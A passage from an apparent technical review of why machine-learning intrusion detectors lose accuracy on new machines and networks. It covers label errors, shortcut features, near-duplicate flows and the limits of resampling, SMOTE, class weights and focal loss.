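Across the paper's datasets, which include DARPA's E3, this ratio had a correlation of about 0.73 with Magic's area under the curve. With one outlier removed, its correlation with the ratio of true to false positive rates was 0.71. The datasets are few, but the relationship makes sense for a detector that scores nodes by their distance from benign ones.

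If malicious nodes have a distance of 10 and benign nodes a distance of 2, the ratio is 5. Training data that includes more of the machine's benign programs might reduce the benign distance to 1 and raise the ratio to 10. But if the same data also includes downloads like the attacker's, the malicious distance might fall to 3, which would lower the ratio to 3. Detection would be worse even though the training data covers more of the benign programs. Additional data helps only if it reduces the benign distance by a larger proportion than the malicious distance.

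Even on a stable machine, results can differ considerably depending on how researchers construct the graph. They have to decide, for instance, whether one node should represent two runs of the same program, or two connections to the same address on different ports. Under different rules of this kind, Magic's area under the curve on the isolated Windows machine ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, a spread as large as the average loss from training on another host. The results for NodLink and Orthrus varied by less than 0.1.

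#### A move between similar machines

A detector can avoid false alarms on a new machine that closely resembles those in its training data. *Whetstones* (2026) describes a small language model trained to predict events recorded on 12 OpTC computers during one benign day. Its false positive rate on other OpTC computers in the same period was 0.00%.

This is a favourable case, since all of OpTC's computers ran Windows 10 with synthetic activity. The model predicted the next item in the data almost perfectly, with a perplexity of 1.17 (1 would be perfect). The threshold was the 99.5th percentile of benign scores, so about 0.5% of similar benign events would exceed it if all scores were different. A rate of 0.00% suggests that a great many events had identical scores, as expected from very repetitive activity. The result is still relevant to an organisation with hundreds of identically configured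 machines, which could perhaps pool data from them in the same way.

### How labels and model selection affect these results

Studies of host detectors can also reach different results because they evaluate the detectors differently, as Moon and colleagues found when they examined the released code of nine detectors and ran four of them. One source of disagreement is the labels. On CADETS, ThreaTrace uses a list of 12,852 attack nodes, while Orthrus uses a list of 46. Magic's precision on CADETS is 0.944 with the longer list and below 0.001 with the shorter one, for the same alerts. Orthrus's developers report in a USENIX article that they compared the DARPA data with its documentation by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes where earlier work had labelled thousands.

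The comparison between the list of names and the learned detectors holds up reasonably well against this objection, because Guerra and colleagues used the same labels for all of them and left out processes whose role in the attack was unclear. The absolute scores hold up less well. On CADETS, Guerra and colleagues report an attack detection precision of 0.87 for Velox, while Moon and colleagues report 0.18. The two evaluations differ in their labels, how they divide the data and how they choose a saved model, and Moon and colleagues had also corrected an error in Velox's code.

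That error gave the detector information about how often a node occurs. Velox is supposed to use only attributes such as names and paths, but in each batch of events, its released code multiplied a node's features by 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of times the node is the destination of an edge. The features doubled for a node with one such edge and grew by 1% for a node with 100. Moon and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in this step, with node type as the only feature.

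| Recording | Attack detection precision with the error | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 0.220 | 0.0013 |
| THEIA | 0.647 | 0.0005 |

These models found attacks almost entirely through an accidental signal of how many incoming edges a node had. On another machine, a harmless program with few incoming edges would receive the same enlarged features as an attack. When the models used word2vec features instead of node types, correcting the error lowered the score on CADETS by 0.38 on average but had no clear effect on THEIA. Guerra and colleagues ran Velox through PIDSMaker, which contains the error, so their CADETS score for Velox may be too high. The list of names is not affected by the error, so a lower score for Velox would widen the list's lead.

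The audit also raises the question of whether scores on Tencent's data are too high, because those tests used the detectors' released code. Orthrus's code chooses a saved model by its results on the test data, so its scores could be too high. Magic's code chooses a threshold in the same way, but the threshold cannot affect its area under the curve. Flash's and NodLink's code does neither, and the origin of Kairos's preset limits is unclear. The bias would probably raise Orthrus's scores in every row of the table, so it does not obviously explain the losses between machines. Flash, whose code does not use test labels, had the largest loss of all when it trained on the real user's computer.

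Detector rankings also carry over poorly between datasets. NodLink was the best of the five on the mining attack, with an area under the curve of 0.92, because the attacker's encoded command lines were so unusual. In Moon and colleagues' evaluation on THEIA, NodLink's attack detection precision rounds to zero, and an analyst would have to check about 149,000 of its highest-scoring nodes to find every attack campaign. Huang and colleagues similarly measured a balanced accuracy of 0.47 for NodLink on the same recording. These differences make any single detector's result on a new machine hard to predict from benchmarks.

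### From these tests to a new machine

Only one of these studies trained detectors on a real user's computer and tested them on another machine, and it covered one pair of such computers and one attack. The 44 malicious nodes in that attack are closely related, so they provide much less evidence than 44 separate attacks would. All of the study's data comes from one organisation. Guerra and colleagues tested detectors only on machines that were also in the training data. Any conclusion about how detectors perform on new machines is therefore partly inference.

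A detector that has learned mostly repetitive activity will probably raise many more false alarms on an office computer than it did in the benchmark. On the changeable computer, about 20% of processes had only unknown log entries, even though the training data came from that same computer. If a detector flagged half of these processes, its false positive rate would be at least 10%, about 40 times that of the list of names on THEIA. Moving the detector to a different computer would presumably add more unknown activity.

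The effect on attack detection is less clear. An attack could be easier to detect if the new machine is quieter and harder if it is busier. The attack may also change. According to research cited in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024), recordings of the same malicious program on two computers often have little in common. This would affect a supervised detector most, since it relies on attack examples from other machines.

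Before installing a detector, a developer can compare the names of programs on the new machine with those in the training data. This gives a first estimate of how many programs are missing from the training data, and it requires no labels or attacks. The comparison would miss familiar programs with a new workload, such as a database server that starts to run large exports.

None of the tests varied the number of programs in the training data while keeping the machine, the attack and the amount of data the same. The evidence that rarity itself causes false alarms comes from researchers who sorted the alarms afterwards, on one computer. A simple way to test this directly would be to train a detector repeatedly on the same number of events, give one program a larger share each time, and count how often that program and all the others trigger an alarm.

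## Tests between network datasets and what explains the losses

Researchers have seldom moved a host detector to another machine, but many have trained a network detector on one dataset and tested it on another. Their results suggest a simple argument:

1. Network detectors learn from imbalanced data.
2. They do badly on networks that were not in those data.
3. Therefore imbalance causes the failure.

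Even if the first two statements are true, the third doesn't follow. The same datasets also contain wrong labels, near-identical flows and shortcuts, any of which could make a detector fail elsewhere. If imbalance were the main cause, detectors trained on balanced data would lose much less performance on a new network, and reducing the imbalance would reduce that loss.

### How much detectors lose on another dataset

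Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*, trained four anomaly detectors on 50,000 benign flows from CIC-IDS2017, and again on 50,000 from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. When the test data came from the other dataset, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 67%, a relative loss of 25.63%. Attacks made up about 73% of both test sets, so labelling every flow an attack would have been more accurate than the average detector tested on the other dataset. The mean area under the ROC curve fell from 0.93 to 0.65.

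Supervised detectors did no better. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, used the same two datasets and a corrected version of each, called LycoS. They trained four classifiers, from a simple linear one to XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The mean Matthews coefficient was 0.95 within datasets and 0.29 between them. (The second figure should be 0.27, because the published mean counts one coefficient of −0.15 as positive.)

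These datasets share a maker and many attack tools, but two tests from 2026 used datasets that were less similar. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) paired UNSW-NB15 with TON_IoT, which contains traffic from connected household and industrial devices. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset had an accuracy of 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. When it was trained on the other dataset, its accuracy was 39.5% on UNSW-NB15 and 38.1% on TON_IoT.

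Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial test network. F1 was 0.97 on that dataset but fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, a recording of 104 connected devices, and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, a dataset from an industrial control system.

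F1 also depends on the attack share, which was about 50% in the Edge-IIoTset test data but 10.6% in Gotham and 7.3% in WUSTL. This difference explains little of the fall in F1. On Edge-IIoTset, the decision tree detected 95.1% of attacks and flagged about 0.7% of benign traffic. With the same rates and an attack share of 7.3%, its F1 would still be 0.93. Hakim and colleagues argue that testing on balanced data can reverse which network looks harder. But their reported precision and recall imply that their "balanced" test sets contained about 10% and 37% attacks, so that conclusion is unreliable.

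### Large losses at every attack share

The second step of the argument therefore holds, at least for public datasets. Whether the first step holds depends on which imbalance it refers to. All these datasets have far more examples of some attack types than others, but several contain at least as many attacks as benign flows.

| Study | Attack share of training data | Measure | Same dataset | Other dataset |
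|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkerken and colleagues | 0% | Mean accuracy | 90% | 67% |
| Cantone and colleagues | 17–27% | Mean Matthews coefficient | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Hakim and colleagues | about 50% | F1 | 0.97 | 0.09–0.28 |
| Hossain and colleagues, trained on UNSW-NB15 | 64% | Accuracy of random forest | 95% | 38% |
| Hossain and colleagues, trained on TON_IoT | 78% | Accuracy of random forest | 99.8% | 40% |

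The losses in the table can't be ranked because the measures differ. Large losses occur whether the training data is balanced, mostly benign or mostly attacks, so a shortage of attacks relative to benign traffic can't be the common cause.

The random forest in Hossain and colleagues' test gives another reason to doubt that class imbalance caused the losses. Its published precision and recall imply that, when trained on UNSW-NB15, it flagged 38% of the attacks in TON_IoT and about 62% of the benign flows. That is a balanced accuracy of 0.38, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. When it was trained on TON_IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15, its balanced accuracy was about 0.34. Imbalance in training mainly shifts the decision threshold. If attacks still tended to score higher than benign flows, a badly placed threshold would push balanced accuracy down towards 0.5 but not normally below it. The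 model had learned a relationship that was partly reversed on the other network.

Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, reached 77.8% accuracy when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT. It flagged nearly every record as an attack, and 78% of the test records are attacks, so the accuracy doesn't show that the classifier transferred well.

The anomaly detectors were trained only on benign traffic, although Verkerken and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose settings and thresholds. They attribute the loss mainly to a different mix of attacks. Port scans, which were easy to detect in 2017, are absent from the 2018 data, and infiltration attacks became harder to detect. This cannot explain the whole loss, because on the same 2017 test set, detectors trained on 2017 data had a mean area under the curve of 0.96 and those trained on 2018 data had 0.64. Either the benign training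 traffic differed in ways that affected the detectors, even though both datasets generated it from the same user profiles, or the settings chosen on one dataset did not suit the other. Within-class imbalance could have contributed if some benign activity was rare in one dataset and common in the other, but nobody has counted the behaviour groups.

Cantone and colleagues came closest to holding the attack share constant. They trained a separate model for each of 12 attack types and cut the benign traffic to ten flows per attack. For seven of the types, 40 of 112 transfers had a Matthews coefficient above 0.5, while none did for the other five. One of those five is Slowhttptest, a tool that ties up a web server with very slow requests. It was not short of examples, with 5,499 flows in the 2017 data and 139,890 in the 2018 data, and the limit on benign traffic kept it from being swamped.

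Extreme imbalance may still contribute in some cases. Cantone and colleagues describe an experiment with NF-BoT-IoT-v2, where only 0.36% of flows are benign, and a NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15. Models trained on the UNSW data had a mean F1 of 87.9% on NF-BoT-IoT-v2, but models trained on NF-BoT-IoT-v2 had a mean F1 of only 9.4% on the UNSW data. A model that had learned to flag almost every flow as an attack would also score poorly on the UNSW data. The 87.9% doesn't show good transfer either, because flagging every flow in NF-BoT-IoT-v2 would give an F1 of 99.8%.

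### Losses that begin on the same network

Most of these studies compare a transfer test with a random split of one dataset. Campos's tests with held-out attack campaigns, described earlier, provide a stricter baseline. The best F1 on CIC-IDS2017 was 0.596 in these tests and 0.997 with random splits. Where a dataset doesn't identify campaigns, the recording day serves as a substitute.

Combining these results with the transfer tests roughly shows how much of the loss comes from the new network. The table shows balanced accuracy. For the held-out campaigns, it gives the result from the best of four tree depths. The figure for the random split is calculated from the published precision and recall.

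| Test data | Model | Random split | Campaigns held out, same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.680 | 0.658 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | | 0.723 | 0.543 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | | 0.790 | 0.787 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | | 0.680 | 0.617 |

On CIC-IDS2017, the random forest lost 0.32 when it had to recognise an unfamiliar campaign on the same network, and only another 0.02 when all its training data came from a different network. XGBoost lost more from the change of network, especially on the 2017 data. The comparison probably understates the loss from moving to a new network, because the transferred models' training data often included the tool used in the test. When campaigns were held out, by contrast, a model might have to recognise password guessing over SSH, a remote login protocol, when the only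 password guessing in its training data was over the file-transfer protocol FTP.

Imbalance can't explain the drop between the first two columns. Campos reduced the majority class only for the stricter tests, so the highest score came from the less balanced training data.

The leakage of near-identical flows described earlier is a more likely explanation. Cantone and colleagues found that only 56 of the 105,550 Slowhttptest records in LycoS's version of the 2018 data are distinct. After a random split, almost every test record of this attack has an exact copy in the training data. In *Characterizing the Impact of Data-Damaged Models on Generalization Strength in Intrusion Detection*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) trained randomised decision trees on a thousandth of CIC-IDS2017, about 2,830 flows. The trees had an F1 above 98.5% on the other 2.8 million flows and close to zero on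 the 2018 data.

Removing exact duplicates before splitting the data, as Verkerken and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because flows from the same attack run can still be very similar.

#### Did balancing the training data help?

In Campos's test of models trained on the 2017 data and applied to the 2018 data, XGBoost caught 23.5% of attacks, AdaBoost (another method that combines many simple trees) caught 36.7% and the random forest caught 68.3%. Between 88% and nearly 100% of their alerts were correct. When trained on the 2018 data and applied to the 2017 data, the models caught between 30% and 63% of attacks, and only 26% to 54% of their alerts were correct.

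These figures would be direct evidence against imbalance as the main cause of the losses if the training data was balanced. Campos describes random undersampling, which discards majority-class examples during training, just before listing tasks that include the transfer test, so it was probably used there. But the description of the transfer test itself doesn't mention undersampling, and Campos gives no target ratio.

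Whether benign flows were undersampled makes only a limited difference. Without undersampling, attacks would have made up 20% of the 2017 training data and 58% of the 2018 data, and neither is a severe imbalance. The attack types are very uneven either way, because discarding benign flows doesn't change the proportions among attacks.

### Wrong labels

According to Cantone and colleagues, *Error Prevalence in NIDS Datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) found wrong labels on 6.67% of flows in CIC-IDS2017 and 7.53% in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For some attacks, more than 75% of the flows were affected. Liu, Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows from the original packets and relabelled them. Campos repeated the test with held-out campaigns on this relabelled version of the 2017 data.

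| | Original CIC-IDS2017 | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack share | 19.7% | 24.1% |
| Best F1 | 0.596 | 0.949 |
| Share of attacks caught by that model | 47% | 91% |
| F1 across all eight models tested | 0.289–0.596 | 0.797–0.949 |

The worst model on the corrected data beat the best model on the original data, although the share of attacks hardly changed. This is strong evidence that how a dataset is built can matter far more than a modest difference in class proportions.

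It is weaker evidence about labels in particular, because the corrected version also differs in other ways. That version keeps only successful attacks, which removes failed attempts that may look much like ordinary traffic. It also divides packets into flows differently and has 91 features instead of 78.

The corrected version also has a third infiltration campaign, which may matter a lot. Campos merged port scans into the infiltration class, which in the original data seems to consist of one campaign with 158,804 port-scan flows and another with 36 infiltration flows.

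With the port scans held out, a model had only those 36 flows to learn the class from, and the model that sorted attacks by type recognised none of the held-out infiltration flows. On the corrected data, it recognised most of them. Infiltration makes up 46% of the attack flows in the corrected data, so one additional campaign could have raised the overall score considerably even with no change to the labels.

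Better labels also don't guarantee better transfer. The mean Matthews coefficient was 0.36 in tests between the two original datasets but 0.19 between their LycoS versions, which recalculate the features and relabel the flows. Cantone and colleagues labelled the 2018 flows from the official attack schedule, so errors may remain. Correct labels may help a detector recognise a new campaign on the same network without helping it much on a different one.

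### Features that differ between datasets

A detector can also fail because the same column means something different in the new data, or has no values there. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 contains no TCP flags, the markers that open and close a connection, so Hakim and colleagues set all four flag features to zero. The datasets also differ in what they describe, which is single packets in Edge-IIoTset and whole flows in WUSTL. The decision tree flagged 98% of the attacks in WUSTL and about 99% of the benign traffic, which is no better than chance. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the missing flags from the effects of other differences between the networks.

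Hossain and colleagues faced a similar problem because UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT share only seven features, including duration, protocol and the numbers of bytes and packets in each direction. They used these seven in the transfer tests but all available features in the tests within each dataset, so part of the loss could come from having less information. Testing the seven-feature models on the dataset they were trained on would have shown how large that part was.

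Using identical features doesn't prevent the losses either. Cantone and colleagues cite tests on four datasets converted to the same NetFlow format. The mean area under the curve for autoencoders still fell from 0.97 when they were trained and tested on the same dataset to 0.61 when they were tested on a different one.

### Shortcuts

Attacks in CIC-IDS2017 ran at scheduled hours, so the time of a flow largely reveals its label. D'hooge and colleagues found that decision trees relied on the timestamp more than on any other feature in the dataset. The timestamp is useless or misleading on the 2018 data, which has different dates. Randomised trees trained on the 2017 denial-of-service day did no better than chance on one day of 2018 attacks. After the researchers removed the timestamp and four other influential features, the trees detected 72.4% of these attacks, and 99.5% of their alerts were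 correct.

Port numbers can be a shortcut too, since an attack tool in a test network may always use the same port. Hakim and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing port numbers with four broad categories: none, well-known, registered and dynamic. The models came to depend on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port. The table shows how common this absence was among attacks.

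| Dataset | Attack records without a destination port |
|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset (training) | 40.5% |
| Gotham | 0.42% |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 0.09% |

A rule that covers two fifths of the attacks in training thus covers almost none on the other networks.

Even a feature that describes the attack itself can be tied too closely to one configuration. Low Orbit Ion Cannon (LOIC) is a tool that floods a web server with requests. In LycoS's version of the 2018 data, all 289,328 LOIC web-flood flows have a mean packet length of exactly 140.571429 bytes. In the 2017 version, the values form three clusters. Cantone and colleagues conclude that the dataset makers ran the tool with different settings. By flow count, this is one of the best-represented attacks in the 2018 data, but its flows seem to come from a single configuration, which leaves a gap in the dataset's coverage of attacks.

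Campos suspects another shortcut in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where a model recognised cross-site scripting surprisingly well. Flow records don't include the text of web requests, where the malicious script would be. The model may have learned timings or packet sizes that depend on how the dataset's makers ran the attack.

Balancing the classes does not remove any of these shortcuts. If a developer discards half of the benign flows at random, the timestamp separates the remaining flows just as well. Copying attack flows also copies their ports and packet lengths.

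### Where imbalance does explain failures

The best evidence that imbalance has an effect comes from classifying attack types. On UNSW-NB15, with parts of the recording held out, Campos's random forest had a balanced accuracy of 99.3% when separating attacks from benign traffic and 38.2% when sorting flows into ten categories. XGBoost scored 96.9% and 25.4% on the same tasks. Campos attributes the low scores largely to the extreme imbalance among the attack types, which remained after undersampling the benign class.

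In many of these errors, the model detected an attack but gave it the wrong label. It often labelled "Analysis", "Shellcode" and denial-of-service flows as "Exploits", a category with more examples than any of the three. An operator would still get an alert, but the wrong label would mislead them about what to do next.

The data contained enough information to recognise most of the rare types. When Campos trained a separate detector for each attack type, with everything else as the negative class, recall was above 95% for all but one type. These detectors may also have produced many false alarms. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a separate detector for distributed denial of service raised recall from 0.2% to 68.4%, but only half of its alerts were correct. This was the largest attack class in the dataset, with 1.26 million flows, so a shortage of examples can't have caused the original low recall.

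Rarity is also a plausible reason for some missed attacks, but its effect is hard to isolate. D'hooge and colleagues trained detectors on the 2017 infiltration day, when 36 of the 288,602 flows were attacks. None did much better than chance on the 2018 infiltration data, but the attacks had also changed. The 2017 attacker used the Metasploit attack toolkit, while the dataset's makers list the network scanner Nmap for 2018.

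Comparing two similarly rare attacks suggests that the number of flows matters less than how similar an attack is across the two datasets. CIC-IDS2017 has 1,956 flows from machines controlled by a botnet and 2,180 flows from web attacks. The table gives the best balanced accuracy that D'hooge and colleagues report for each.

| Attack | Flows in 2017 data | Tested on 2017 data | Tested on 2018 data |
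|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Web attacks | 2,180 | 98.9% | 77.7% |

The best botnet detector was trained on only 0.5% of the 2017 botnet day, a sample containing about ten botnet flows. Both years' recordings include the same botnet program, Ares, so a few examples may have been enough. The researchers picked the best models from a very large number by their results on the 2018 data, and most botnet models did much worse. The 98.9% therefore shows what is possible with few examples, but a developer couldn't have known in advance which model to choose.

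Imbalance among attack types can explain why a detector confuses or misses rare types, even on the network it was trained on. It doesn't explain why detectors also fail on common attacks, why they fail after training on balanced data, or why some rank benign flows above attacks. Narrow coverage better explains many of these failures, since a dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of flows from one attack run with the same settings.

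### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varied only the attack share and then tested the detectors on another network. Such an experiment could use the corrected versions of both CIC datasets. Campos left out the corrected 2018 version only because its 63 million flows required too much computing power and storage.

The researchers would select 10,000 attack flows from a fixed set of campaigns and add different amounts of benign traffic, so that attacks make up 1%, 10% or 50% of the training data. Each amount should contain the same behaviour groups in the same proportions. They would then test every detector on unseen campaigns from its own network and on the other network, and calculate

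transfer loss = score on own network − score on other network

The area under the ROC curve would be a suitable score because it does not depend on the proportion of attacks in the test data or on where the threshold is set. Balanced accuracy at the detector's own threshold would show how much the threshold adds to the loss.

| Attack share in training | Outcome A: own network | Outcome A: other network | Outcome B: own network | Outcome B: other network |
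|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In outcome A, balancing improves both scores but the transfer loss stays at 0.20, so imbalance makes the detector worse on both networks but doesn't cause the transfer loss. In outcome B, the loss shrinks to 0.02, so imbalance caused most of it. The score on the other network improves in both outcomes, so readers of a study that reported only that score might conclude that balancing had solved the transfer problem, even in outcome A.

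To measure the rival causes, the researchers would repeat the experiment with three further changes:

- the original labels or the corrected ones, on exactly the same flows
- features with or without ports and timings
- 10,000 attack flows from one campaign or 1,000 from each of ten

With three attack shares, this makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 training sets for each network. Testing all the combinations is worthwhile because the causes can interact. Imbalance does little harm when the features separate the classes cleanly, and a shortcut separates them cleanly on the network where the detector was trained. The harm from imbalance may therefore appear only after someone removes the shortcut or moves the detector to a network where the shortcut fails.

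The public data can't support the whole design. CIC-IDS2017 has only one campaign each of SQL injection, cross-site scripting and botnet traffic, so comparing one campaign with ten would require new recordings. Two networks also provide only one pair, so the result might depend on a peculiarity of either network.

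## Resampling and reweighting

The usual remedies for class imbalance change either which examples a detector trains on (resampling) or how much each example counts (reweighting). They are easy to apply because they need no new recordings, but for the same reason they add no information about attacks or programs missing from the existing ones.

### Discarding, copying and interpolating examples

Random undersampling discards randomly chosen examples of the largest class until the classes reach a target ratio. This can remove rare benign programs altogether, which turns within-class imbalance into a coverage gap. In the earlier example, a compiler produces 0.1% of a server's benign events, or 1,000 in a million. If the recording also contains 1,000 attack events, balancing the two classes leaves 1,000 benign events, and on average one of them comes from the compiler. The chance that none does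 is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

*Study of Multi-Class Classification Algorithms’ Performance on Highly Imbalanced Network Intrusion Datasets* (Bulavas, Marcinkevičius and Rumiński, 2021) uses a gentler form of undersampling. It keeps N × (1 − √s/2) examples of a class that has N examples and makes up a share s of the data. A class with 83% of the data keeps 54% of its examples, and one with 0.001% keeps 99.8%. The formula still treats all benign traffic as one class, so it doesn't protect traffic from rare benign programs.

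Random oversampling copies examples of the smaller class. Ten copies of an attack have the same effect on the average training error as one copy with ten times the weight. Bedi, Gupta and Jindal (2020) object in *I-SiamIDS* that copying leads to overfitting, where the model learns the particular examples too closely to recognise others.

SMOTE tries to avoid this by creating new examples between existing ones:

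1. Choose an example x from the rare class.
2. Find its nearest neighbours in the same class, usually five.
3. Pick one of them at random, x′.
4. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and add the example x + u(x′ − x).

Here is the result for two invented attack flows, with u = 0.5.

| Feature | Flow x | Neighbour x′ | Synthetic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol number | 6 (TCP) | 17 (UDP) | 11.5 |
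| Packets | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Bytes | 100 | 2,000 | 1,050 |
| Mean bytes per packet | 50 | 200 | 125 |

No protocol has the number 11.5. A variant called SMOTE-NC avoids this error by taking categories such as the protocol from the neighbours. It doesn't correct the mean in the last row, which should be 175 for 1,050 bytes in six packets, so no real conversation could produce this record. A flexible model might learn to classify inconsistent records as attacks, which wouldn't help it recognise real attacks.

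SMOTE also can't show a detector what other campaigns look like. Bulavas and colleagues turned five flows of Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory, into 2,999 in their training half of CIC-IDS2017. Five flows form only ten pairs, so all the synthetic flows lie on at most ten straight lines between the originals. Full balancing can also make most of the training set synthetic. *Improving IoT Intrusion Detection Through SMOTE-Based Oversampling and Extended Multi-Model Evaluation* (2026), which detects attacks from the power consumption of connected devices, used SMOTE to enlarge its training set from 51,720 examples to 335,517, so 85% of the enlarged set was synthetic.

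### Class weights and focal loss

Class weights leave the data alone and multiply each example's error by a number. The usual "balanced" setting is

weight of a class = all examples / (number of classes × examples in the class)

With 10 attacks among 10,000 events, each attack has a weight of 500 and each benign event a weight of about 0.5, so both classes contribute equally to the average error.

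Focal loss changes the weights during training, depending on how well the model already classifies each example. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, then

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

With γ = 0, focal loss is the ordinary logarithmic loss. Higher values reduce the influence of easy examples. Sutradhar and Venkatesh (2026) settled on γ = 1.5 in *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD*. That value gives the following results for two invented events.

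| | Easy benign event, p = 0.99 | Hard attack, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.0101 | 1.61 |
| Factor (1 − p)^1.5 | 0.001 | 0.716 |
| Focal loss | 0.0000101 | 1.15 |

A thousand such benign events add 10.1 to the total ordinary loss, about six times as much as the attack adds. With focal loss they add only 0.01, and the attack adds more than 100 times as much.

Focal loss weights examples by difficulty rather than class size, so it also emphasises traffic from a rare benign program that the model classifies badly, which could reduce false alarms. However, it also emphasises mislabelled flows, because a model that has learned the right pattern gives the wrong label a low probability. This is a drawback with poorly labelled datasets such as CIC-IDS2017.

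### Why class weights act like a lower threshold

In an earlier example, 40 attacks and 200 benign flows had identical features, so a detector had to treat all 240 alike. A flexible model trained with the ordinary loss gives each flow a score of 40/240 = 0.17, and with a threshold of 1/2 it misses all 40 attacks. If each attack has a weight of 10, the score becomes 400/(400 + 200) = 0.67, and the detector flags the whole group. Lowering the original model's threshold from 1/2 to 1/11 has the same result.

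In general, a weight of w on attacks multiplies the odds by w. If s is the original score and s_w the score after weighting,

s_w / (1 − s_w) = w × s / (1 − s)

so s_w is above 1/2 exactly when s is above 1/(1 + w). Copying each attack ten times, or discarding nine tenths of the benign flows, changes the odds by the same factor on average. None of these changes affects the order of the scores. This is the earlier score correction for a different attack share, in the opposite direction.

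The equivalence requires a model flexible enough to give each set of similar flows its own score. The scores must also be calibrated, so that about 17% of the flows with a score of 0.17 are attacks. A small model trades off accuracy between different kinds of flow, so weights can change which features it uses, and the ranking may get better or worse. Weights can also help when scores are coarse, as in a forest of 100 trees, where thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01 have the same effect.

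Many studies compare a model trained on resampled data with one trained on the original data, using a threshold of 0.5 for both. If the first model detects more attacks, the second may only have needed a lower threshold. A fairer comparison would tune both thresholds on validation data or use average precision.

### Weighting behaviour groups

Weighting behaviour groups can change the order of the scores, which changing a threshold can't do. Suppose ten attacks have the same features as one compiler event, and ten other attacks have the same features as 100 web server events. Without weights, their scores are 10/11 = 0.91 and 10/110 = 0.09. The weights calculated earlier for a developer's machine are 600 for the compiler and 0.21 for the web server. With these, the scores become 10/610 = 0.02 and 10/31 = 0.32, so the second set of attacks ranks above the first.

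The cost of large weights is a smaller effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It is the number of equally weighted events that would estimate the average error equally well, if events are independent and their errors vary about as much in every group. For n events in groups with share π_g in the training data and q_g in the new environment, it equals n / Σ(q_g² / π_g). Reweighting a million server events for the developer's machine therefore gives

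1,000,000 / (0.2²/0.95 + 0.2²/0.049 + 0.6²/0.001) = 1,000,000 / 360.9 ≈ 2,800

Almost all of the reduction in effective sample size, to 2,800, comes from the compiler, which has 1,000 events but 60% of the total weight. Undersampling to the same mix would be worse, since it would keep only 1,667 events. Recording another 9,000 compiler events would raise the effective sample size to about 27,000, while 9,000 more events in the server's usual mix would barely change it. The 2,800 figure is probably too high, because events from one run of a compiler are far from independent.

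Large weights also make neural networks harder to train, because a network usually learns from small batches of examples. A random batch of 128 server events has an 88% chance of containing no compiler event. When it contains one, that event's weight of 600 makes up about 92% of the batch's total weight. *Cyber Intrusion Detection by Using Deep Neural Networks with Attack-sharing Loss* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) warns that such sensitivity to the make-up of a batch can keep training from converging. Including compiler events in batches more often, instead of giving them a large weight, would make training steadier.

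Setting group weights requires knowing how common each program is in the new environment. Training for the worst group avoids this requirement by minimising the highest average error of any group. One way is to start with equal weights and, after each training step, multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its error), then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If two groups have errors of 0.1 and 2 and η is 0.5, their weights change from 0.5 each to 0.28 and 0.72.

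In the earlier example of a model with a single output, ordinary training left the compiler with an error of 98 when it made up 1% of the data. Training for the worst group puts the output midway between the two programs, so both have an error of 25 whatever their shares of the data. With the alarm threshold at 50, the compiler no longer triggers an alarm, but the web server's error has risen from 0.01 to 25. An attack would therefore have to differ more from the web server's usual behaviour to stand out.

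A program whose activity is inherently unpredictable keeps gaining weight at the expense of the others, because its error stays high. Both group methods also require a record of which program produced each benign event. Host recordings often include program names and command lines, but flow records usually don't identify the program.

### Weights in large neural networks

Weights may have little lasting effect on a network large enough to fit all its training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 on several kinds of network, task and data. The weights made a large difference early in training, but after enough training most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

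A short calculation shows why. Let m be the logarithm of the odds that the network gives to an example's correct class. When m is large, the ordinary loss is about e^(−m), and with a weight of w it is

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing m by ln 256, or about 5.5. That matters while m is around 5. A network that can separate the classes perfectly keeps increasing m as training continues, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less.

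Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The L2 result fits the calculation, since the penalty keeps m from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of a chosen weight therefore depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with class sizes.

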